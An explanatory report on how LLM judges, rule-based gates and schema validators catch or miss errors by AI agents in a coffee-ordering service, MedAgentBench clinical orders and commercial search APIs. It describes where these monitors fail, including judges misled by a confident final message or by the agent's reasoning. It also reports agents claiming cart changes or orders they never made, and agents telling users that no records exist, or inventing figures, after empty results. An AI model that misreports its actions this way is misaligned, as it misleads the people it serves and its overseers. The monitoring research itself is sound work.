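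Even an attentive customer can approve a wrong value. In the tablet case, the agent asked the customer to confirm a refund to the Mastercard before making the call, and the customer said yes. The customer knew which card they wanted but not what the shop's policy allowed, and the gate's rule stopped the refund. The gate can miss errors too. If the agent had chosen the cheaper of the customer's two tablets by mistake, the gate would probably have accepted the return, because the customer owned that tablet too. The customer could have noticed that error in the confirmation message.

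## A food-ordering agent in production and the judge that passed its errors

τ²-bench has an answer key for each task, but a company that runs its own agent seldom has one for each conversation, so it may rely on an LLM judge. Sawyer Zhang, Alexander Wang and Sophie Lei work at Lumivate, which built an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In *Catching One in Five*, they measured how many of the agent's errors the company's automatic checks caught. The agent was already in use, but a program generated the conversations they tested it on.

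### The agent, the judge and the gate

The agent converses in English, Mandarin or a mixture of the two. It searches the menu, changes the customer's cart, answers product questions and applies dietary restrictions. It may place an order only after the customer explicitly confirms it.

For each test conversation, or round, the program picks one of 34 kinds of scenario, such as a large group order or a cancellation. Most rounds contain five to nine customer messages. Two automatic checks follow:

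- **The judge** reads the transcript and gives a pass or fail in three categories: intent, brand voice and personalisation. It can also write a note about a suspected bug. A fail in any category goes into a log of problems.
- **The gate** decides whether the agent passes. It fails a round only if the agent crashes, returns nothing or breaks a rule that somebody has coded for that turn. It does not read the judge's scores or notes.

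To find out what these checks missed, reviewers read the full conversations and the tool calls. They recorded a fault as a "pattern" only if it recurred across several rounds, scenarios or languages.

### Results by batch

| Rounds | What the reviewers found | Caught automatically | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 166–196 | 9 recurring patterns | 2 (22%) | 6% to 55% |
| 166–265 | 23 distinct defects | 0 (0%) | 0% to 14% |
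| 1–160, a new set after fixes | 85 confirmed issues, 14 new patterns | no rate given | |

The rows cannot be averaged, because a pattern covers several rounds and a defect is a single fault. The "one in five" in the title refers to patterns. The researchers also list 0 of 100 rounds as a detection rate for the middle batch, but some of those rounds were presumably fine, so the figure is only the share of rounds that the gate marked as failing.

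The paper credits the gate with the two catches in the first row. This is hard to reconcile with the second row, because rounds 166–196 are also part of the larger batch, in which the gate failed nothing. The judge's log therefore probably caught the two patterns. If so, the log caught 2 of 9 patterns and the gate caught none of the 23 defects.

### 125 notes and no failures

The judge had often written something down. In the 220 rounds of the latest test set, it wrote a suspected-bug note in 125.

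| Subject of the note | Notes | Filed under brand voice | Rounds the gate failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation or another safeguard | 105 | 104 | 0 |
| Cart contents | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Anything else | 11 | 8 | 0 |

The judge's form had three categories, of which brand voice was the loosest, and none covered confirmation or cart contents. Half of the 30 patterns that reviewers found across all batches fell outside these categories. They concerned safeguards, safety, recovery after a change of plan, and details the agent must track, such as the cart.

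The gate would have ignored the notes wherever the judge filed them. In an older set of 381 rounds, the gate rejected 121, all because the agent had returned nothing. In another 144 of those rounds, the agent replied and the judge wrote a note about quality, and the gate passed them all. The result of 0 in 23 therefore depends heavily on how the gate handles the judge's notes, and it would have been the same if the judge had noticed all 23 defects.

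The researchers sorted the judge's notes by keyword but did not match them to confirmed defects, so the notes do not show how accurately the judge spotted defects, and some may have been false alarms. In a separate exercise, two people labelled 80 rounds without seeing the judge's output. One found defects in 15 rounds and the other in 9, with 8 in common, so at least one of them found a defect in 16 rounds (20%). The judge wrote notes on 57% of its rounds. If the 80 rounds were typical, at most about 35% of the rounds with notes had a defect that either person would have found. A gate that failed every round with a note would then mostly fail rounds that both people would have considered fine.

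The researchers propose adding the missing categories and letting a low score fail the round, but have not tested this. More categories may not be enough for a weak judge. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RankJudge*, generated pairs of conversations and planted one flaw in a single turn, such as an answer that contradicts an earlier one. They asked 21 models to identify the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw. The weaker models tended to give the same type repeatedly, though they had seven to choose from.

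### "Confirm my order" after two other questions

In one test conversation, the customer asks for the total for a flat white, then how much caffeine it contains, then whether it is stronger than a latte. The last message is "ok cool, just confirm my order". The researchers give the customer's lines but not the agent's replies, so suppose the agent first quoted one flat white at $5.50. To see whether it placed the right order, a checker must compare four things:

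| Evidence | If all went well | What could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's quote, three messages earlier | One flat white, $5.50 | The quote itself |
| The cart when the customer confirms | One flat white | A latte, added after the question about lattes |
| Calls to place an order after the confirmation | One | None, or two |
| The order record | One flat white, $5.50 | A different item, quantity or price |

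The agent could end with "Your order is confirmed" in all of these cases. Advani found that a confident closing can mislead judges, so the final message would be a poor guide to whether the order is correct even if it were less ambiguous. Both questions about coffee strength are requests for information, so neither should have changed the cart. To tell whether either did, a checker has to compare the cart before and after each question.

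Some errors can be found only by comparing the order with what the customer said. In another test conversation, the customer asks what is in the cart, mentions a dairy allergy and tells the agent to confirm anyway. The order may match the cart and still contain milk.

The researchers argue that a judge scoring one turn at a time cannot detect errors like these. They rate its ability as "medium" for faults visible in one message, such as an invented statistic, and from "low" to almost none for faults that span turns. These grades are rough and not backed by measured rates. The 105 notes about confirmation and other safeguards also cast doubt on the explanation, because they suggest that the judge saw more of the conversation than a single turn.

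It is easier to check whether an order exists at all, because a rule can look for the call that places it. *Layer-Isolated Evaluation* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a case at Lumivate where such a rule would have been useful. After a batch of fixes meant to stop the agent from placing unconfirmed orders, it began to ignore real confirmations. In about half of the rounds from the affected period, an explicit "confirm" led to no order. The automatic failure rate barely changed, and reviewers found the problem by reading conversations.

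None of the company's 238 rule-based tests covered this. Zhang and colleagues report components without tests as "uncovered" instead of counting them as passes, so the gap was at least visible. They also recreated two bugs from the agent's history, and the tests missed both.

Finding that an agent made a call doesn't show that the service accepted it. In *ClawBench* (2026), a test of everyday online tasks, an agent put a Big Mac and 20 Chicken McNuggets in a cart and said both items were correct. But its last request lacked the cart's ID, and no order went through.

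### Why a price needs the cart record

A wrong price or total appears in a single message, but a judge cannot catch it from that message alone. "Your total is $11.00" is correct for two flat whites at $5.50 and wrong for three. To check it, the judge needs the items, quantities and options in the cart, the price list and any discount. Lumivate's judge did not compare quoted prices with the cart, and the researchers rate its ability to catch wrong prices as low.

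Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde (2026), in *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification*, built this comparison into a simulated shop. A model picks out each claim the agent makes about a price, the stock or the cart total, and a program checks the number against the catalogue and a cart rebuilt from the successful tool calls. By this check, 1.1% to 4.5% of these claims were wrong for eight small open models. According to their analysis, even a transcript that includes every tool call and reply is not enough to verify such claims without the catalogue and the cart.

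The tool log is enough to check whether the agent did what it announced. Between 5% and 16% of the cart changes agents announced had no matching tool call. In one conversation, an agent told a customer that it had added a cap and a beanie, and the customer replied that the cart had not changed.

Zhang and colleagues use a simpler rule for totals, which recomputes the price of a test cart from the price list and compares it with the expected amount in cents. This tests the pricing code but not what the agent tells the customer. It also doesn't check whether the cart is the one the customer wanted, so if a latte also costs $5.50, an order for the wrong drink has the right total.

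### Correcting a judge's count

An operator may still want to estimate the true error rate *p* from an imperfect judge. The standard correction from the first section, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening, uses the share of rounds flagged (*r*), the detection rate (*D*) and the false alarm rate (*F*):

*p* = (*r* − *F*) / (*D* − *F*)

Lumivate's gate does not flag wrong carts or ignored confirmations, so for these errors *D* and *F* are both zero. Then *r* is zero whatever *p* is, so an agent that always makes these errors gets the same result as one that never does, and the formula becomes 0/0. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) rules this case out by requiring that *D* − *F* not be zero.

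A gate that reports zero can be informative if the operator knows its detection rate, so the researchers go too far in treating every such gate as uninformative. Zero flags in 100 rounds is compatible with a flag rate of up to 3.7%. If the gate is known to catch 80% of faulty rounds, the true error rate is at most about 4.6% (3.7 / 0.8). The limit rises to about 18% at a detection rate of 20%, and at 2% there is no limit.

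A nonzero count gives the formula something to work with. Suppose a judge flags 10% of rounds and catches 20% of the faulty ones.

| False alarm rate *F* | Estimated true error rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 1% | 47% |
| 5% | 33% |
| 10% | 0% |

The researchers did this calculation for false alarm rates of up to 5% and detection rates of 18% to 22%, and concluded that a gate like this would undercount errors by a factor of three to six. That result depends heavily on the assumed false alarm rate. At a rate of 10%, shown in the last row, which they did not include, every warning could be false. Lumivate has not measured its judge's false alarm rate, and the 20% detection rate is a share of patterns, whereas the formula needs a share of rounds, so the factor is only an illustration, as the researchers acknowledge.

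A weak judge can even overcount errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that whether a judge overcounts or undercounts depends on the true error rate. A judge that catches 20% of faulty rounds and wrongly flags 5% of correct ones will report too many errors whenever fewer than about 6% of rounds are faulty.

To measure *D* and *F*, people have to label a sample that the judge has also scored. In one example by Lee and colleagues, about 200 labelled answers were enough for a 95% interval less than 10 percentage points wide, but their judge was much better than the one in the table. By their formula, the estimate of 47% would have an interval roughly 40 points wide, even if people labelled 100 faulty and 100 correct rounds and the judge scored an unlimited number.

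The width grows as *D* − *F* shrinks, and this difference can change with the model under test. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), one judge had a *D* − *F* of 0.38 on one model's biology answers and 0.09 on another's.

A random sample reviewed by people avoids the problem, because it gives an estimate even if the gate flags nothing. One of Lumivate's two annotators found defects in 15 of 80 rounds. If the sample was random, the estimated error rate is 19%, with an interval of 12% to 29%, without using the judge. Judge scores can reduce the number of human labels needed. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes a method that combines these scores with randomly chosen human audits. In simulations, its estimates remained valid when the judges were biased or shared the same mistakes.

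### How reliable the reviewers were

All of these estimates use human review as the ground truth. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if reviewers make mistakes, a judge's measured detection rate is really its rate of agreement with them. Lumivate's annotators disagreed on 8 of the 80 rounds, and in 7 of those one annotator had missed a real defect.

The count of 23 defects comes mainly from one analyst's reading. A second reading might change that count, but the gate would still have caught none of the defects, because it failed no rounds in that batch. The catch rate of 2 in 9 is less robust, since one more catch would raise it from 22% to 33%. For the newest batch, reviewers, one per scenario, raised a total of 147 suspected issues, and a verifier tried to refute them. The verifier confirmed 85, rejected 22 and left 40 unresolved. The researchers call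 this process human-in-the-loop but describe the verifier as "prompted", which suggests that models did some of the reviewing.

The study covers one company's agent for one brand, and the researchers do not name the model behind the judge. Their generator also favoured complicated scenarios, such as cancellations and conflicting time slots, which produce many errors that span several turns. Ordinary customers ordering a coffee would probably run into fewer such errors.

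## Wrong doses, units and patients in a simulated health record

Nobody knew exactly which of Lumivate's conversations contained an error, so every detection rate for its judge depended on how carefully people had read them. To remove that uncertainty, Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, took correct runs of clinical tasks, made 416 copies with one known error in each, and had six LLM judges assess the copies and the originals. The tasks come from MedAgentBench, a public test in which an agent looks up patient records and places orders.

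### A potassium order and three ways to get it wrong

*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulated health record system with 100 de-identified patients. Two internal-medicine physicians wrote its 300 tasks, most of which involve a single action, such as finding a laboratory result or placing an order. The agent reads and writes records through FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health records, and has at most eight rounds to finish each task.

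In one kind of task, the agent checks a patient's potassium and orders replacement potassium if the result is below a threshold. The dose is 10 milliequivalents (mEq) for every 0.1 below the threshold. The mEq is the usual unit for potassium, and 1 mEq of potassium is about 39 mg. If the threshold is 3.5 and the result is 3.2, the dose is (3.5 − 3.2) / 0.1 × 10 = 30 mEq. The order below is invented but uses field names from the software company Medplum's guide to FHIR, *Representing Prescriptions and Medication Orders*.

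```json
{
  "resourceType": "MedicationRequest",
  "status": "active",
  "intent": "order",
  "subject": { "reference": "Patient/S1000417" },
  "medicationCodeableConcept": { "text": "Potassium chloride, oral" },
  "dosageInstruction": [{
    "doseAndRate": [{
      "doseQuantity": { "value": 30, "unit": "mEq" }
    }]
  }]
}
```

Three of Ghafouri's errors would each change one value in it:

| Error | Changed value | Result |
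|---|---|---|
| Tenfold dose | "value": 300 | Ten times the intended potassium |
| Wrong unit | "unit": "mg" | 30 mg, which is less than 1 mEq |
| Wrong patient | "Patient/S1000471" | The potassium goes to someone who may not need it |

All three orders have the right format. MedAgentBench's server also acknowledges every order without saving it, so the agent would see no sign of a problem. A maximum dose would block the order for 300 mEq but not the one for 30 mg, while a list of permitted units would do the reverse.

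Some orders state the dose more than once. In a sample potassium order from HL7, the organisation that maintains FHIR, the strength appears in the drug's name and again in a line of free text. Software could compare such entries and catch an error in one of them. But if the agent miscalculated the dose before writing the order, the entries would probably all show the same wrong dose.

A later version of the test is meant to prevent the miscalculation. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, MedAgentBench v2 gives the agent built-in calculation tools and a memory that adds an instruction after each failure.

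### How current agents do on longer clinical tasks

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) uses harder tasks. Its 100 cases are adapted from real consultations between primary care physicians and specialists, and take 27 tool calls each on average. The server saves the agent's orders, so a program can look them up afterwards. The cases contain 670 checkpoints in total, and an agent must pass every checkpoint in a case to pass that case. In May 2026 the best model, GPT-5.5, passed 46% of its attempts.

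Newer models do better. *InclusionMed* (2026), a project that reruns medical benchmarks, published these results in November, with one attempt at each case:

| Model | Cases passed | Action checkpoints failed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 59% | 13.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 55% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 53% | 15.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47% | 26.8% |
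| GPT-6 Astra | 46% | 19.6% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 41% | 25.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 19.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 33% | 22.3% |

The last column covers the 112 checkpoints that test whether the agent placed the right orders. About 22% of all failed checkpoints concerned orders, and 51% concerned clinical reasoning.

Neither study reports how many orders contained a wrong value. The grading program looks for a prescription with the right drug, dose range and frequency, so a wrong dose and a missing order fail the checkpoint in the same way. Missing orders are probably more common. Liu and colleagues examined the failures of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 and found that in most action failures, the agent had described the right action in its notes but never created the order. In one run, Opus wrote that the patient needed an urgent cardiology referral but did not place it.

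Liu and colleagues count some dose problems in a different category, classing an omitted dose as a reasoning failure, along with an omitted monitoring plan. Some separate evidence suggests that models are weak with numbers. *InclusionMed* scored the ten best models on six skills using a set of questions from clinicians, and medical calculation had the lowest median, at 47 out of 100.

### Planting one error in a correct run

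Ghafouri had two open models, gpt-oss 120B and Qwen3 32B, attempt every MedAgentBench task twice to get correct runs. Only three of the 300 original tasks require a medication order, so Ghafouri added 15 more potassium and magnesium tasks. The benchmark's grader accepted fewer than half of the 1,260 runs.

A run also had to pass a stricter rule-based checker, which verifies that the agent used the right patient, looked up the required laboratory result before ordering, calculated the dose correctly, reported values that match the record, and submitted the orders it said it had submitted. Where the agents had produced no suitable run, Ghafouri scripted one from the reference solution. This gave 193 originals, 56 of them scripted.

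The eight types of error include the three in the potassium order and a wrong clinical code, such as the code for a different drug or test. In the other four, the agent:

- ignores a laboratory result, for instance by ordering potassium when the level is normal;
- skips the laboratory check that should come before an order;
- reports a value that contradicts the record;
- claims to have placed an order that it never submitted.

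When an error changed a lookup, Ghafouri ran the changed lookup on a fresh server, so the altered copy contains the reply the agent would have received. Sixty other copies had harmless edits, such as an extra zero after the decimal point. These edits made little difference to the judges.

### Paired discrimination

A judge can have a high detection rate on planted errors without noticing any of them. In Mohammadi's support desk, the agent's reply was identical in the faulty and correct runs for four of the six fault types. A judge that read only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the fault type, and flagged the matching correct runs just as often. When Mohammadi ran the same judge on a newer version of the software that serves the model, the judge flagged only 20% to 26% of those faulty runs, although the text was the same.

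A smaller judge was more extreme, flagging 397 of 400 runs, with a detection rate of 99% and a false alarm rate of 100%.

Mohammadi therefore proposed measuring paired discrimination, and Ghafouri adopted it. It is the share of altered runs that the judge flags minus the share of their originals that it flags:

Δ = (*b*₁₀ − *b*₀₁) / *n*

Here *b*₁₀ is the number of pairs in which the judge flags only the altered run, *b*₀₁ is the number in which it flags only the original, and *n* is the total number of pairs. Suppose a judge reviews 100 pairs and flags both runs in 50, only the altered run in 30, only the original in 5, and neither in 15. Its detection rate is (50 + 30) / 100 = 80%, but its paired discrimination is (30 − 5) / 100 = 0.25. Gurram used the same subtraction to isolate the effect of a wrong argument.

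Paired discrimination is close to the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, but it can differ because an original with several altered copies counts once for each copy. In Ghafouri's study, gpt-oss 120B detected 96% of errors with 14% false alarms, a difference of 82 points, but its paired discrimination was 0.77. The originals it wrongly flagged must have had more altered copies than average.

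### What the judges needed to see

Ghafouri gave each judge four versions of every run, each with more evidence than the last. The table shows averages for six open-weight judges instructed to check each step.

| What the judge sees | Δ, final answer unchanged | Δ, final answer changed | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Plus the agent's tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
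| Plus the record system's replies | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Plus the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

About three quarters of the planted errors, including all the dose and unit errors, left the final answer unchanged, so a judge given only the answer cannot detect them. The judge did no better when the error had changed the answer, because without the record a potassium of 3.2 looks as plausible as one of 3.9.

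The record system's replies raised paired discrimination the most, by 0.39 over the tool calls alone. With the full run, including the agent's reasoning, paired discrimination was 0.75 across all errors.

A judge's record on dangerous errors can also mislead, as the second row shows. Ghafouri rated the potential harm of each error, and 12 errors received the highest rating, which covers permanent harm and death. Judges that saw the tool calls but not the replies caught all 12, but they also wrongly flagged 39% of the correct runs. A hospital that used such a judge would have to check a large part of the agent's work by hand.

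Reading the agent's reasoning did not help the judges overall, and it made values that contradict the record harder to catch, lowering paired discrimination for them by 0.18. The reasoning may make the false value seem better supported, but Ghafouri did not test this explanation.

The judge's instructions mattered less than the evidence it saw. When the evidence was the same, switching between an overall verdict, a check of each step and a clinical safety checklist changed paired discrimination by at most 0.10. Mohammadi found a larger effect in one comparison, where the judge saw every step and the faults left the reply unchanged. Paired discrimination was 1.00 when the judge had to check each step and 0.69 when it had to judge the reply.

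### Judges caught most wrong doses but not misreported values

With the full run, paired discrimination was between 0.83 and 0.93 for wrong patients, doses, units and codes, but between 0.45 and 0.74 for missing steps and misused evidence. Ghafouri had predicted the opposite, that missing steps would be easier to catch than wrong values.

Judges did well on wrong values here, although they missed them in earlier tests. The difference is probably that a MedAgentBench run contains everything a judge needs, while Gurram's judges had only a description of the task. The MedAgentBench task specifies the patient and the dosing rule, and the record system's reply contains the laboratory result, so a judge can redo the calculation and see that 300 mEq is wrong.

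The lowest figure, 0.45, was for reported values that contradict the record, even though the correct value was in the text. Ghafouri read the explanations for 40 "safe" verdicts and found nine in which the judge had noticed the contradiction but passed the run anyway. Better instructions could fix those cases, for example by telling the judge to fail any run that reports a value different from the record, but they would not help where the judge never compared the two numbers.

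Medical training did not make a judge more reliable. MedGemma 27B, a version of Gemma 3 27B adapted for medicine, failed to flag four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges flagged all nine. Its overall paired discrimination was also lower than Gemma's, at 0.73 against 0.81. Nine cases are too few to estimate how often MedGemma would miss an overdose, but they are enough to show that operators should test a medical model before choosing it as a judge.

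### The grader, the checker and the judges

Ghafouri compared the judges with two other ways of finding the same errors. The benchmark's grader has the answer key, while the rule-based checker has the patient's full record but not the answer key.

| Planted error | Copies | Grader | Rule-based checker | Average judge | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
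| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | 100% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 100% | 30% | 99% | 100% |
| Laboratory result ignored | 60 | 100% | 100% | 78% | 85% |
| Laboratory check skipped | 38 | 0% | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Reported value contradicts the record | 60 | 100% | 70% | 49% | 35% |
| Order claimed but never submitted | 60 | 100% | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong clinical code | 60 | 100% | 0% | 95% | 100% |
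| All | 416 | 91% | 71% | 84% | 87% |

The grader does well because it has the correct order for comparison, which a hospital's software would not. The only error it misses is the skipped laboratory check, because it grades the submitted order, which is the same whether or not the agent checked the potassium level first. The patient in such a run would not be harmed, but an agent that habitually skips the check will eventually treat someone whose level is normal.

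The checker misses errors that its rules don't cover. Ghafouri's description of it does not mention clinical codes, and it caught no wrong codes. It also caught only 30% of the unit changes, presumably because many of its comparisons use only the number. A rule comparing the unit with the one in the dosing instruction would be simple to add, and a similar rule could check codes wherever the instruction specifies one.

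A majority vote helps only when most judges are right. It raised detection of unsubmitted orders from 80% to 90%, but it caught 35% of misreported values, compared with 49% for the average judge. The judges also tended to miss the same errors. Combining all six judges raised paired discrimination to about 0.85, compared with 0.81 for the best single judge.

Flagging a run when either the checker or a majority of the judges detects an error catches 97% of the errors. The table shows that the checker finds every case of five error types, and the judges find every wrong unit and every wrong code, so the remaining 3% must all be misreported values. This implies that 11 to 14 of the 60 misreported values went undetected.

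The 97% has no matching false alarm rate. Ghafouri chose the originals partly because they passed the checker, so the checker could not raise a false alarm on any of them. On a hospital ward, it might flag orders that a physician would consider fine, and these false alarms would add to the judges' own.

### How many warnings would be real

Gemma 3 27B, one of the two best judges, detected 85% of the errors. Its false alarm rate rounds to 3%, and Ghafouri's other figures imply that it was about 2.6%, or 5 of the 193 originals. Applied to 10,000 runs, these rates give:

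| | 1% of runs are wrong | 5% of runs are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong runs | 100 | 500 |
| Real warnings | 85 | 425 |
| Correct runs | 9,900 | 9,500 |
| False warnings | 257 | 247 |
| Share of warnings that are real | 25% | 63% |

Because the estimate rests on only five false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be between about 1% and 6%. At an error rate of 1%, roughly 13% to 50% of warnings would then be real.

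The judge gpt-oss 120B has the highest detection rate, but its warnings would be among the least reliable. It flags 14% of correct runs, while the smaller gpt-oss 20B detects only 71% of errors but flags about 1% of correct runs. At an error rate of 1%, only about 6% of 120B's warnings would be real, compared with at least 40% of 20B's. If a second program can easily check each warning, 120B is the better choice because it misses fewer errors. But 20B may be better if a pharmacist has to stop work and read the chart, since people who see mostly false warnings may start to dismiss them.

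An operator could not easily use the judges' stated confidence to decide which warnings to read first. Ghafouri asked for the probability that the run was unsafe, but many judges gave high numbers to runs they had just called safe, apparently reporting confidence in the verdict instead. Repeating the same judgment also gave a different verdict 6.6% of the time.

### Planted errors and ordinary ones

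Of the 34 original runs that contain a medication order, 32 were scripted rather than produced by an agent, which suggests that the two agents seldom completed such an order cleanly. A scripted run may lack the repeated lookups and changes of plan found in an agent's run, so a wrong number may stand out more in it.

The planted dose errors were also large, each ten times too high or too low, so the study does not show whether a judge would notice 40 mEq in place of 30. An agent could easily make that smaller mistake by misreading a result of 3.2 as 3.1 or by using an older test result. A maximum dose set high enough to allow normal treatment would not stop it. The rule-based checker should catch it because it recalculates the dose from the record.

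Each altered run contains exactly one error, but an agent that misreads a chart may make several related mistakes. These could be easier to notice, or they could look consistent with each other. Ghafouri assigned the levels of harm by rule, and no clinicians reviewed them, so the judges' results on the most dangerous errors depend on an untested ranking. The study also used fairly small open-weight models as judges, not the leading models of late 2026.

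A quarter of the 1,260 unaltered runs broke at least one of the checker's rules, most often through a missing laboratory check, an incorrect order, or an order that the agent claimed to have placed but never submitted. At that natural error rate, more than 90% of Gemma's warnings would point to real errors if its measured rates still held. Of the 587 runs that the grader had accepted, nine (1.5%) broke a rule. In all nine, the agent was right not to place an order but had not looked up the result that would justify the decision.

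Ghafouri did not report how well the judges caught natural errors. Mohammadi's judge caught natural early stops much less often than planted ones, so Ghafouri's judges could also catch natural errors much less often than planted ones.

### When one rule does not give the dose

MedAgentBench states the dosing rule in the task. *Don't stop the heart*, a 2026 study of potassium dosing, criticises this as too simple, because even a small dosing error can cause a fatal heart rhythm. For the study, a panel of clinicians wrote a dosing guide and 20 cases that were more complicated. GPT-5-chat, an older model, answered each case three times, recommending a dose, a route, follow-up tests and other treatment.

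Its average accuracy was 45% without the guide and 65% with it. The dose was among the items it most often got wrong. It reported high confidence in every answer, so a rule that sends only uncertain orders to a person for review would have missed every error.

These answers were text recommendations, not orders in a record system, but an agent would have to make the same decisions before entering a dose. They also suggest that Ghafouri's judges had an easy version of the problem, because a judge can only recalculate a dose if it knows the rule. Tests on real patients' records could show how much harder the work becomes. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on a medication review system in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, and they note that very few models are evaluated on real clinical data.

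When 54 clinicians reviewed the potassium cases, they agreed at least somewhat with the guide's recommended treatment 66.8% of the time. A checker built on that guide would therefore reject some orders that a competent physician would sign and accept some that the physician would change.

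## Web services that accept a wrong value without an error

A commercial database of business contacts lets users filter people by seniority and employer size. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent it four searches that differed only in the values of those two filters.

| Seniority | Employees | Records returned |
|---|---|---|
| vp | 51,200 | 28,417 |
| vice_president | 51,200 | 0 |
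| vp | 51-200 | 160,884 |
| vp | left out | 160,884 |

All four calls reported success. The first result is correct, because the service uses a comma in ranges and "vp" for vice-presidents. The second search used a word not on the service's list, and an agent could easily conclude that no such people exist. In the third, the service evidently ignored the range, since it returned as many records as it did without one. More than 132,000 of those records are for people at companies of the wrong size, but nothing in the response shows this. An agent that receives 160,884 contacts has no second figure to check that number against, whereas Ghafouri's judges could recalculate a dose from the patient's record.

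### Which mistakes produce an error

Li and colleagues repeated this kind of comparison at 27 vendors. For each parameter they did the following:

1. They ran a search without the parameter, twice, to see whether the results were stable.
2. They added a valid value, such as "vp".
3. They replaced it with a variant that a language model might plausibly write, such as "vice_president" or "VP".

They then compared the number of results and the first five records. If the variant gave the same results as the valid value, the service had interpreted it correctly. If it gave the same results as the search without the parameter, the service had ignored it. An empty result also counted as a silent failure if the valid value had returned results.

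Of 219 variants, the services understood 47. The other 172 divide sharply by where the vendor had stated the rule.

| Where the rule appears | Error | No error |
|---|---|---|
| In the schema | 111 | 0 |
| Only in the written description | 17 | 44 |

Li and colleagues reached all of the vendors through Monid, a company that sells access to many services through one interface and checks each request against the schema before passing it on. Monid's validator raised 110 of the 111 errors, and those requests never reached a vendor. The table shows that a validator can enforce a rule written in the schema, but not that vendors enforce their own schemas. The researchers disclose that they are affiliated with Monid.

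API schemas often lack the rules that software needs to reject a wrong value. Across 2,501 public API descriptions with 721,320 parameters, 7.5% of the parameters list their permitted values and 15.2% have at least one rule that software can check. Many parameters, such as a person's name, have no fixed list to publish. But 40.1% of the descriptions state at least one rule in prose that is missing from their schema.

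### Zero results reported as fact

Li and colleagues also gave 12 models ordinary requests and let them search the live services. When asked to find information security staff at US companies, agents tried "information security", "security", "cybersecurity" and "infosec" as the department. The service lists these people under the department "it", so every search returned zero results.

Of 192 full runs, 94 ended with an empty result. The agent tried again in only 11 of them and never found a value that worked. In 41% of the 94 runs, the agent told the user that no such people existed, and in 28% it did so without qualification. In one run, it replied that "there are no people working in engineering roles at US companies". In 12%, the agent invented a figure, such as 5 to 7 million engineers.

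Repeating the search without the filter would reveal the problem, since a database with millions of employees presumably contains some engineers. The agent must not then present the unfiltered result as the answer. One agent dropped the department filter after two empty results and received 42,619,384 records of all kinds.

### Fifteen research services

In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) probed 15 public research services without going through a company like Monid. Eleven of them answered at least one request containing a plausible mistake as if the request were correct.

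| Mistake in the request | Services tested | Services that gave a misleading result |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly wrong filter name | 15 | 10 |
| Typo in the value of a valid filter | 14 | 3 |
| More records per page than the service allows | 14 | 6 |

The largest error was at ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules, which returned a count of 2,921,148 instead of 4,225. A person might notice an error that large, but iNaturalist, which collects wildlife sightings, returned a count that looks reasonable, 18,185 instead of 11,212.

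The figure for typos comes from a lenient count. Five other services searched for the misspelled value as written and usually found nothing. Dip and colleagues count this as correct because the services ran the search as requested, but the agent would get the same uninformative zero results as in the search for "vice_president".

### Testing a count with further searches

Dip and colleagues built a set of checks that run in the software around the agent. The main check uses simple arithmetic. Suppose a catalogue holds 120 tumour samples, 90 of which passed quality control. The agent asks how many tumour samples passed, but the service ignores the quality condition.

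1. The agent's search returns 120 instead of 90.
2. The software asks for tumour samples that did *not* pass. The service ignores this condition too and returns 120.
3. The software asks for all tumour samples and again gets 120.
4. The first two counts should add up to the third, but 120 + 120 is 240.

With a working service the numbers would be 90 + 30 = 120. In general, for conditions *A* and *B*:

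*N*(*A* and *B*) + *N*(*A* and not *B*) = *N*(*A*)

The software repeats the test for each condition, so a search with three conditions needs six extra queries. If a service cannot search for "not *B*", the software can change the filter's value and see whether the count changes. This second check caught 26 of the 28 misnamed filters that the research services had ignored. On the three services that ignored typos in values, one check or the other flagged all 15 typos tested and none of the 15 correct spellings.

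Software can check a list of records more directly, by testing whether each record meets the conditions, but it cannot detect a matching record that the service left out.

If a count fails the check, the software runs the search and the check once more. After a second failure, it removes the number from the response and instructs the agent to search differently or say that the count cannot be determined. If the agent still gives an unverified number, the software rejects it twice and then answers that the count cannot be determined.

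### A warning was not enough

Dip and colleagues compared this with milder measures by having seven open models answer 36 counting questions from a simulated catalogue with planted faults. The table shows the results when a fault was present.

| Protection | Wrong | Correct | No count given |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 16.4% | 9.6% |
| Permission to answer "cannot be determined" | 73.3% | 16.4% | 10.3% |
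| Warning that the count failed the check | 70.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% |
| Warning and permission | 18.2% | 5.0% | 76.8% |
| Number withheld | 1.7% | 2.4% | 95.8% |

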